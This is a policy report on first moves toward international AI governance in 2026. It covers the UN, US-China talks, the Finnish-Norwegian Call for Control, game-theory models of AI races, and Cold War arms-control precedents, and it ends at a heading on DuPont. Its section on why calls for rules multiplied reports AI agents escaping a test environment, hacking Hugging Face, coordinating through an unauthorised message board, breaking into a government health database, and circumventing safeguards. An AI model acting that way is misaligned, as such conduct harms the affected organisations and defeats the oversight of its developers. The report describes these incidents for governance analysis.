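# Early steps toward international AI governance: what the United Nations, major powers and AI companies can do first, and how to tell whether it works

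## What an early step is, and where international AI governance stood in late 2026

International AI governance is the set of rules, promises and institutions that governments and companies use to manage the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence across borders. Since 2023, much of the diplomacy has concerned frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability of their time. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build these models, but their failure or misuse can harm people in any country.

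International rules on AI were still limited in late 2026. At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risk. He told reporters that protections remained fragmented and that governments too often "are playing catch-up", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

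A full treaty on frontier AI would need the consent of governments that disagree about whether such a treaty should exist. Faster progress requires a smaller step that one government, UN body or company can take alone and that makes others more likely to follow.

### The basic terms

A first move is a step that one actor, or a small group, takes before others have agreed to do the same. The Finnish President, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made one on 21 September 2026 when they issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The United States and China did not sign, and The Jakarta Post also listed Britain, France, Japan and India among the absent. If Stubb and Støre had waited for these six countries, there might have been no statement. They left the text open for later signatures.

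A first move can be an action rather than a document. For example, a company can admit outside testers before its competitors do, or a government can offer, unprompted, to warn a rival about accidents.

Momentum means that early steps by some actors make others more likely to take comparable steps. Diplomats use the word more loosely. On 20 November, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, spoke of momentum after noting that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) puts the figure at 128 of 194 speeches, up from five delegations four years earlier. Whichever count is right, it measures attention,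 and leaders can mention AI in a speech without taking any action afterwards.

The signatures come closer to meeting the definition of an early step. At its launch, the Call for Control had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 included both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the president of the European Commission. Two months later, Gill counted 32 states and the Commission, an increase of twelve states. This doesn't prove that the twelve joined because of the launch. They could have been reacting to the same alarming news as the first twenty, and some of them might have signed a different text if Finland and Norway had stayed silent.

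Shared principles are standards of conduct for AI developers and states that rival governments accept in the same words. One example is the 2021 framework on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that of the hundreds of sets of principles on the ethical use of AI, UNESCO's has the most member states behind it.

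The condition about the same words is stricter than it looks. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel, a line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. The two official texts, both given in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use different terms. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", the term President Donald Trump prefers, and the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI". The difference hardly matters for an incident channel, but it would matter for a duty to test or report, because someone would have to decide which systems the duty covers.

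A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or treaty body can enforce. In one such commitment, the Call for Control, signatories say they want an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Verification means that others can check whether someone keeps a commitment, and capability thresholds are measured levels of ability at which agreed duties begin to apply. The signatories did not set any thresholds or create an agency or testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The Paris Call of 9 November is also voluntary. In it, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). The promises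 that companies made at Seoul in 2024 and in an accord with the White House in 2026 are voluntary too.

A state that breaks a binding commitment breaks the law, whether or not anyone punishes it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for example, has a binding protocol against blinding lasers. But binding rules can take years to negotiate, which is why people who want quick results start with voluntary texts. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the same treaty since 2014, and Goldberg introduced his interview with Dwan by noting a recent setback in the effort to negotiate a binding ban or limit.

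Some critics think the voluntary route also wastes time. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He said the European Union and the US government could already hold leading developers to account by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against hacking. He is right that enforcement could begin sooner, and nothing in the Call prevents it. But his remedy depends on prosecutors with jurisdiction and the will to use it. It offers less to a country like Kenya, which signed the Call but whose courts have little power over a developer in California.

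### Who can act

The United Nations acts through its member states and its Secretary-General. Member states can negotiate treaties and create institutions. The Secretary-General can convene, propose and warn, but cannot oblige a government to do anything, so Guterres's call in Barbados for a multilateral framework "within the next year" was only a request (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China each hold a veto. On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Council to convene a meeting on frontier AI, the Council's first devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable systems. The Center on International Cooperation described the American and Chinese positions at the meeting as opposite.

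Dwan traces the UN's work on AI to 2013, when a special rapporteur to the Human Rights Council raised the question of weapons that select their targets automatically. Human rights bodies later took up privacy, surveillance and bias. Guterres tried to bring this work together, first with a panel on digital cooperation in 2018 and then with the Global Digital Compact, a framework that member states negotiated as part of the wider Pact for the Future. Dwan worked on those negotiations and remembers resistance to discussing safety at all. Some developing countries suspected that it was a way to keep a powerful technology from them, which was also how they saw the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She now sees governments converging on the need to discuss safety and risk, and calls this very new. In 2025 the UN also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as a standing source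 of expertise.

The United States and China matter most because the leading developers work under their laws. The US government wants talks but rejects anything that resembles supervision. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the US government had asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI. Trump promised on 19 September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, but within a week he had agreed to the incident channel with the Chinese President, Xi Jinping. The US government's opposition to global rules did not prevent it from making a narrow deal with its main rival.

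The two governments keep such deals separate from their competition. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a broader account, reporting that Xi asked for joint work to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

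Most other governments have no frontier developer of their own to regulate. They can still write texts and collect signatures, as Finland and Norway did, and they control entry to their markets. In a video message to the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they may sell. Many states are far from being able to test a model, let alone exclude one. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) counts 27 centres of excellence in a UN-supported network meant to build that capacity, and Guterres has proposed a fund for the same purpose.

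Unlike any government, the companies that build frontier models control those models and are the first to learn what goes wrong with them. Guterres said in Barbados that power was passing from states "to a small number of companies and persons". The American companies that recur in this report are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. A company can publish its safety rules or open its models to outside assessors without anyone's permission, and it can reverse either decision unless an authority has since made the commitment mandatory.

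### Four summits

Before the alarms of 2026, governments discussed these questions mainly at a series of international AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations and the EU issued a statement on sharing good practice and test data between their AI safety institutes. China did not sign, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* found that the text lacked specificity. At Paris in February 2025, about sixty signatories, including China and India, supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration of voluntary aims. The two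 countries have therefore endorsed the same text at two of the four summits, and neither text contained a duty that an outsider could check.

### Why calls for rules multiplied in 2026

AI agents are models that carry out long chains of actions on computers by themselves. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. The UN's Scientific Panel later described how the agents had coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board.

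Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's Prime Minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, publicly warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive still at the company, put the chance above 10 per cent. Within days the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development, as did Elon Musk of xAI. These are judgements about the future, and nobody can verify a figure like Hubinger's, but they mattered diplomatically because they came from within the industry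 that sells AI.

Some developers also paused parts of their work during these months. A company that pauses loses time to its rivals, so governments had more reason to take a pause seriously than another interview or open letter.

The incidents directly contributed to the Call for Control. Its signatories cited systems that had circumvented safeguards in testing and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, along with warnings from scientists and executives. The wider diplomatic interest had other causes too, since the summits began in 2023 and the UN was discussing military AI a decade earlier. The incidents probably explain the timing of the autumn's moves better than their content, because governments that had read the same news asked for quite different things. Finland and Norway wanted states to explore a new institution, while the US government wanted a line of communication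 with Beijing. Bessent said before Shenzhen, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that he also expected an exchange of best practice on testing advanced models before release.

### The moves in order, and what was still ahead

The table gives a selection of the incidents and moves between July and early December 2026.

| Date (2026) | Event | Reported by |
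|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents escape a test environment and hack Hugging Face | Center on International Cooperation |
| 14 September | Microsoft releases a draft code of conduct for developing frontier models | The Straits Times |
| 18 September | Anthropic announces a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation | The Straits Times |
| 20 September | US and Chinese economic officials discuss a channel for AI concerns | The Jakarta Post |
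| 21 September | Finland and Norway launch the Call for Control with leaders from 20 countries | President of the Republic of Finland |
| 21 September | OpenAI publishes proposals on safety and security in frontier development | The Straits Times |
| 21 September | The UN's Scientific Panel warns that current safeguards are "unravelling" | The Straits Times |
| 23 September | The Security Council holds its first meeting on safety risks from frontier AI | Center on International Cooperation |
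| 25 September | The White House announces a US–China dialogue and incident channel | ChinaTechNews |
| 9 November | Governments and AI companies make the pledges of the Paris Call | Teige |
| 16 November | The US Commerce Department further restricts China's access to AI chips | The Straits Times |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military AI decisions | Rediff |
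| 23 November | Guterres asks in Barbados for a risk management framework within a year | The Times of Israel |

As of 4 December, the next large meeting was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), those expected included leaders or representatives from China, Canada and the United Kingdom. The American hosts had placed AI under innovation on the agenda. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, they wanted to discuss faster deployment and the danger of fragmented regulation more than safety rules. They had also excluded South Africa, one of the first signatories of the Call for Control. A common text on frontier risks therefore looked unlikely. A fourth meeting that year between Trump and Xi, which observers expected alongside the summit, was more promising.

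Two offices change hands immediately afterward. Guterres leaves at the end of December, so his successor will inherit a request with less than eleven months left. The United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency from the United States. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, Støre has already told Politico that he would like both the British presidency and the G7, the smaller group of rich democracies, to take up the cause.

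## How one actor's first move can bring others along

Guterres and Støre are both relying on other governments to do what they have asked. A request alone seldom changes what anyone stands to gain or lose, but a first move can. It may reassure a rival who would like to hold back but fears doing so alone, or require enough sacrifice from the mover to show that it is serious. It may also make one of many possible rules the obvious one to adopt, or raise the number of participants enough that the next actor is willing to join.

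### Two games with the same choices

Suppose two developers, or two states, must each decide whether to restrain their AI work or race. The table gives the payoff to either one, and only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If both restrain, each gets 4, and neither gains by breaking away, which would yield only 3. But an actor that restrains alone gets 0, so the decision depends on trust. If the other side restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to restrain will race. If the rival reasons the same way, both get 2 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which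 hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare.

A first move can lower the bar for restraint even if nobody's opinion of the rival changes. Suppose one side arranges verification that gives early warning when the other races. Restraining alone then does less damage, so it is worth 1 rather than 0. The expected value of restraint becomes 1 + 3p, and the bar falls to 1/2. The developer who put the chance of the rival restraining at 60 per cent will now restrain.

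If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3 in the original table, perhaps because the winner expects a lasting military or commercial lead, the actors face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p and restraint is still worth 4p, so restraint would be the better choice only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even an actor certain of the rival's restraint will race, because 5 is better than 4. A first move can therefore bring the rival along only if it changes the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would lower its value back to 3 and restore the threshold of 2/3. Macron's proposed condition on market entry could act as such a penalty if the lost sales were large enough.

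These calculations assume that both sides choose at the same moment. If one side openly restrains first, the other no longer has to guess what it will do. A rival with stag-hunt payoffs gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it restrains too. A rival with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs gets 4 by restraining and 5 by racing, so it races and leaves the first mover with 0. If the first mover races instead, either kind of rival also races, and the first mover gets 2. Restraining first is therefore the better choice when the chance of facing a stag-hunt rival is above 1/2, or above 1/3 if verification has raised the payoff of restraining alone to 1. An open first move requires less trust than a simultaneous choice, provided the rival can see that the restraint is real.

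### Reassurance and costly signals

In practice, neither side knows the other's payoffs. Kydd (2000) found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy players can still reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a two-round version of an earlier model. A benign state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile state gets 2 for exploiting the other and 1 if both cooperate, with the other payoffs unchanged. The first round's payoffs are the second round's multiplied by a weight. If the weight is very low, a hostile state will cooperate in the first round so that it can exploit the other in the second, when more is at stake. If the weight is too high, a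 benign state won't risk cooperating in the first round. At weights in between, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so two benign states can recognise each other.

The size of that middle range depends on the payoffs. If each side starts with a 20 per cent belief that the other is benign, the stakes in the first round must be between 40 and 67 per cent of those in the second. If the belief is 10 per cent, the range is only 20 to 25 per cent. Kydd held that a suitable range exists however low the initial trust, but this is not true for all payoffs. If a hostile rival gets 5 for racing alone and a benign one gets 4 for mutual restraint, as in the two games above, there is no workable range below a trust of about 29 per cent, because any stake small enough for a benign side to risk is also small enough for a hostile side to give up for the later prize.

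Yoder and Haynes also tested the game in a laboratory. Middle-sized stakes worked best, as expected, but the players cooperated less often than expected and low initial trust did more harm. Although laboratory subjects aren't heads of government, anyone who proposes a reassuring step should expect it to persuade less than the theory predicts.

In the first round, the benign state sends a costly signal, an act that an actor without serious intent would be unwilling to imitate. A speech in favour of safety does not qualify, because anybody can give one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public promise that they would suffer at home for breaking. They sink costs when they spend resources in advance, whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops.

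An AI company can tie its hands by signing a contract that lets customers claim damages if it skips a safety test. It can sink costs by delaying a product and permanently losing sales. Tying hands works only if someone notices a breach and can punish it, and there may be no one to do so when the commitment is voluntary and the subject technical. Sinking costs doesn't stop the company from changing course a month later, because it can't recover the lost sales whether or not it keeps its commitment.

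According to Martin (2010) in *International Institutions*, joining an institution can work as a commitment or as a signal. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of signalling cost to the two already recognised. The sender keeps incurring instalment costs over time, and can later bring down reducible costs. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. This is encouraging for a small country or company that cannot make a large gesture.

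### Focal points

Two governments may both be willing to restrain AI and still disagree about what restraint means. Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. He called such a solution a focal point. People choose the station because each expects the other to think of it, even though many other places would serve just as well.

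An early text can serve the same purpose. Suppose two governments would each accept any deadline between one day and one week for reporting a serious AI incident. If a third country has already published a rule of three days, both can adopt it without bargaining over the number. The third country needs no power over them and gives up almost nothing. But its rule must be simple, public and early, because if other texts set different deadlines, the two governments would again have to agree on one.

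Focal points work less well when each side has a favourite. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classes standard-setting partly as a "Battle of the Sexes", a game in which both players want to agree but each prefers its own version. In that situation, a government may resist a sensible rule because a competitor wrote it. The choice between "Super Intelligence" and "AI" in the September texts from Washington and Beijing poses the same problem. Both governments may find it easier to accept a draft from a country with no frontier developer.

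### Cascades of joining thresholds

When many actors are involved, whether one moves can depend on how many others already have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the person begins to gain more than they lose by joining. The paper's main example is a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to countries deciding whether to join a treaty.

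If ten governments have joining thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a threshold is the number of others that must join first, all ten eventually join. The government with threshold 0 acts without waiting for anyone, which satisfies the one with threshold 1. Those two satisfy the one with threshold 2, and so on. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, only the first government would join, because every other government would need at least two to join before it. Yet the other nine thresholds would be unchanged, and the average would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

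Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, stated the condition for a full cascade. For every number L from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than L members must have a threshold of L or less. The broken sequence fails this condition at L = 1, because only one government has a threshold of 1 or less. If every member of a group has a threshold of 1, nobody acts, even though each would act as soon as one other did. AI developers may end up in this position if they make only conditional commitments, which are promises that take effect only if named others do the same.

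The example treats every government as equal, but in AI two matter more than the rest, and their weight can help a cascade continue. Suppose the first mover in the broken sequence is so important that the others count it as three governments. Its action is then enough to move both governments with threshold 2 and the one with threshold 3. Those three bring the count to six, and the remaining governments follow in turn.

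The United States and China can also block the process. Suppose eight other governments have thresholds from 0 to 7, the number of governments that must join before each of them does, while the United States and China will each join only after the other. The eight join in turn, so 80 per cent of the governments have joined, but the two that oversee the leading AI developers have not. More signatures from smaller states would not bring them in. The Call for Control has grown without either power, which is consistent with this example, although nobody has measured the thresholds.

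Granovetter found that unequal influence makes cascades fragile. He simulated crowds of 100 in which everybody would otherwise have joined, but let people give extra weight to their friends. In most of the settings he tried, the most common result was a single participant. He also calculated that when crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, either nobody acts or one person acts alone in 51 per cent of cases. A first move that attracts no followers is therefore weak evidence that the others were unwilling, because one missing threshold may fully explain the result.

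Macy and Evtushenko found some reason for hope in a version of the model where people occasionally act before their threshold is reached, or fail to act after it is. A little of this randomness often carried the cascade past a gap. An election or an accident might have the same effect among governments. But people in the model could also drop out, and each departure made the next more likely.

The model is seriously limited for diplomacy because its actors look only at how many others have already joined, whereas governments look ahead, bargain, and sometimes stay out to get better terms. Macy and Evtushenko also noted that Granovetter's article contained no empirical tests. The model is most useful for identifying which actor might join next and asking what that actor is waiting for.

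### Graduated reciprocation

In a 1962 book, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a routine that two hostile powers could use to reassure each other. One side would announce a conciliatory step, carry it out, invite a response and then repeat the process. He called this Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. The best-known attempt at something similar was President John F. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963.

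Osgood set out six rules for the side that moves first (reprinted in Clinton St. Quarterly, 1987). The mover should take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. It should vary the subject and place of its initiatives and keep each step unpredictable until it is announced. Each announcement should come before the act, present it as part of a deliberate policy and explicitly invite a response. The mover must be sincere, because Osgood thought that both allies and enemies would soon detect a pretence. It should also continue for a considerable time even if no response comes or tension rises elsewhere. Under these rules, a mover whose rival does nothing should keep offering steps but not take larger risks.

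Matthew Bunn explained in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step in Osgood's scheme is small and reversible enough to leave the mover's security intact, yet large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary takes the concession and gives nothing back, as critics warn it will, the mover can undo the step without major loss.

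This reply is partly right, but it has two problems. First, an actor with bad intentions could also take a step that it can undo without loss, so a completely reversible step would be worthless as a signal. Kydd's middle range solves this problem, because it calls for a step that would harm the mover somewhat, but not ruinously, if the rival took advantage of it. Second, a mover in a race must take into account the time it loses to rivals, even when it is free to reverse the decision.

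Strict reciprocity has a drawback too. *Trust, Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which one state answers every cooperative act with cooperation and every hostile act with hostility. Hostile states then have a strong reason to behave well, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of their intentions. This is a serious problem if the next step would leave the first mover vulnerable, but it hardly matters if the aim is fewer accidents this year.

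### Which game fits the AI contest?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of rival teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. The model represents enmity between teams with a number e. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

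If n teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams and μ is the importance of capability relative to safety. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the safety level is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is also 1/2. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 4/5. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. In this model, a first move helps by making teams less afraid of a rival winning or by persuading teams to merge.

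Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. With two teams, full enmity and the same μ, the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when the teams learn how capable they are, which looks like an argument against openness.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, and they race. If it is high, pacing is still a stable outcome, but racing no matter what the rival does is not. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, as in the stag hunt.

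In one of their examples, a small loss is enough to stop a leading firm from slowing down. If the firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then goes back to racing itself, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit. It would have earned 0.3448 by racing all along, so the loss is about 1.5 per cent. The same slowdown would earn it more than racing if it expected the rival to catch up and then slow down too.

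Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this delay with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and staff. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, by contrast, news of a close rival only encourages teams to cut corners, because they choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another. Firms that can respond use the same news to detect cheating. A company should therefore be careful about advertising its lead when no restraint exists, and give evaluators generous access once some does.

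Some researchers think the contest between states is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Under this definition, any country that pauses alone loses, and both cut safety to the minimum. This conclusion follows from the definition, which leaves out any disaster that strikes both countries. The paper justifies the definition on the grounds that a government feels the danger of defeat now and expects the danger from AI itself later. This is a plausible description of how some officials think.

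*Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes differently, in the same order as the stag hunt above: mutual restraint first, then racing alone, then a race by both, and restraint alone last. The argument assumes that the leading nations come to understand the risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence.

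An artificial race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how both views can be right. Two players who always develop safely collect 59 points each. Two who never do would collect 68 each, but each risks losing everything. Which game fits the race depends on the size of that risk.

| Maximum risk to an unsafe developer | What two players face |
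|---|---|
| Below about 13% | Both do better if both are unsafe |
| About 13% to 51.5% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| About 51.5% to 92.1% | Stag hunt |
| Above about 92.1% | Safety pays whatever the other does |

These percentages come from an invented game and can't be compared with forecasts about real AI, but their order matters. Reassurance starts to work once players believe that unsafe work endangers the developer itself, so good evidence of that danger can be a first move in its own right. The experiment's main finding, stated in its title, is that the players drawn to unsafe development are those who fall behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up. An offer that freezes the present ranking is therefore unlikely to attract the actor in second place.

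Two other models from 2026 point to limits on what any first move can do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons to race: developers are impatient for the benefits, the hazard falls partly on others, and there is a prize to win. A rival's promise affects the contest for the prize, but a developer with no rivals might still hurry because it wants the benefits soon. In a model of two countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats the deterrence of cheating as temporary. If a leader could win decisively after twelve months at full speed, and the window for stopping it shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement stops deterring cheating sooner.

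Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so deciding which game describes the AI contest is a judgement, and the contest probably contains several games at once. GT-HarmBench classes capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The two main powers fit that division fairly well, since they compete over chips while making narrow deals on safety. Each seems to believe that a lead in capability is worth having even if the other holds back, but neither gains much if the other loses control of its AI agents. Reassurance is therefore most likely to work for incident warnings and safety testing. For a limit on capability, there would have to be a penalty, strong verification or a changed view of the danger before reassurance could help.

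### Five questions for a proposed step

1. What does the step cost the mover? If an insincere actor would gladly pay the same price, others will learn nothing from it. If the price is ruinous, no sincere actor will pay it either.

2. Can the others see it? A secret pause does not change a rival's estimate of p. The mover should be able to name the people outside its own organisation who could confirm that it has kept its word.

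3. Can the mover reverse it, and what would it lose in the meantime? A government can withdraw a declaration in an afternoon. A developer that delays a model for three months can release it later, but the three months are gone.

4. Whose threshold does it lower? The proposer should name the next actor likely to join and say what that actor has been waiting for. A step that would bring in ten small states may still be less useful than one that makes Washington or Beijing slightly more willing.

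5. What response does it invite? "Do something about AI safety" is hard to answer and easy to evade. "Tell us within three days if one of your systems attacks a foreign network, as we now promise to tell you" is a request that a rival can accept or refuse, and everyone will know which it has done.

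## What earlier first moves in arms control and environmental policy achieved

For decades, rival governments have made first moves toward each other, mostly over nuclear weapons. One led to a treaty within eight weeks. In another, which began in 1985, the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests for nineteen months while the United States continued testing.

### Kennedy and atmospheric tests, 1963

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech. He added that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a ban on all tests.

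Kennedy gave up little by making the pledge, because he could hardly have tested in the atmosphere during the following year anyway. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal US paper written two months later, records that his government expected a new Soviet series of atmospheric tests soon and would not be ready for its own until summer 1964. He made larger concessions at home. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military commanders, he promised them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, as Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

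The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech and let its newspapers print it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. On 2 July, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In Moscow he refused to allow even one inspection on Soviet soil. American scientists still insisted that nobody could identify an underground explosion without inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The negotiators therefore left out underground tests and agreed on a text on 25 July. The three governments signed it on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech.

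Eight weeks understates how long the agreement took, though. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, had made a very similar offer of a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections, and Moscow had turned it down. Then came the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments, and months of private letters about inspections. The speech probably also helped, since Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

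The treaty is still in force, and it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. It did not slow the arms race. The superpowers tested underground for three more decades, and Kimball and Boese argue that the end of visible explosions also weakened public pressure for a complete ban.

### Bush and Gorbachev, 1991

In August 1991, a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short- and medium-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but said he would go ahead regardless.

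Most of this suited the United States anyway. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) found that Bush wanted to cut spending and that some in the navy already hoped to get rid of nuclear missiles on surface ships. NATO allies were pressing for the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, which may have seemed less necessary now that precise conventional weapons had worked well in the Gulf War.

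The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied eight days later, on 5 October. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, to take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. Many senior officials in Moscow doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them. The expected savings may have helped, since one Soviet official estimated that the measures would save 11 billion roubles. In January 1992, Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each announced further cuts.

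The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018). Gorbachev's reply can't explain all of that fall. Koch, who worked on arms control in Bush's White House, is quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* as saying that most of the American measures did not require the Soviets to reciprocate. The drawback of moving so fast was that the promises were not legally binding and neither side could verify them, as Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, and there is still no treaty limiting these weapons.

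Who moved first is also debatable. Bush's steps took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). On that reading, Bush was reciprocating.

### DuPont and the ozone layer, 1985 to 1988

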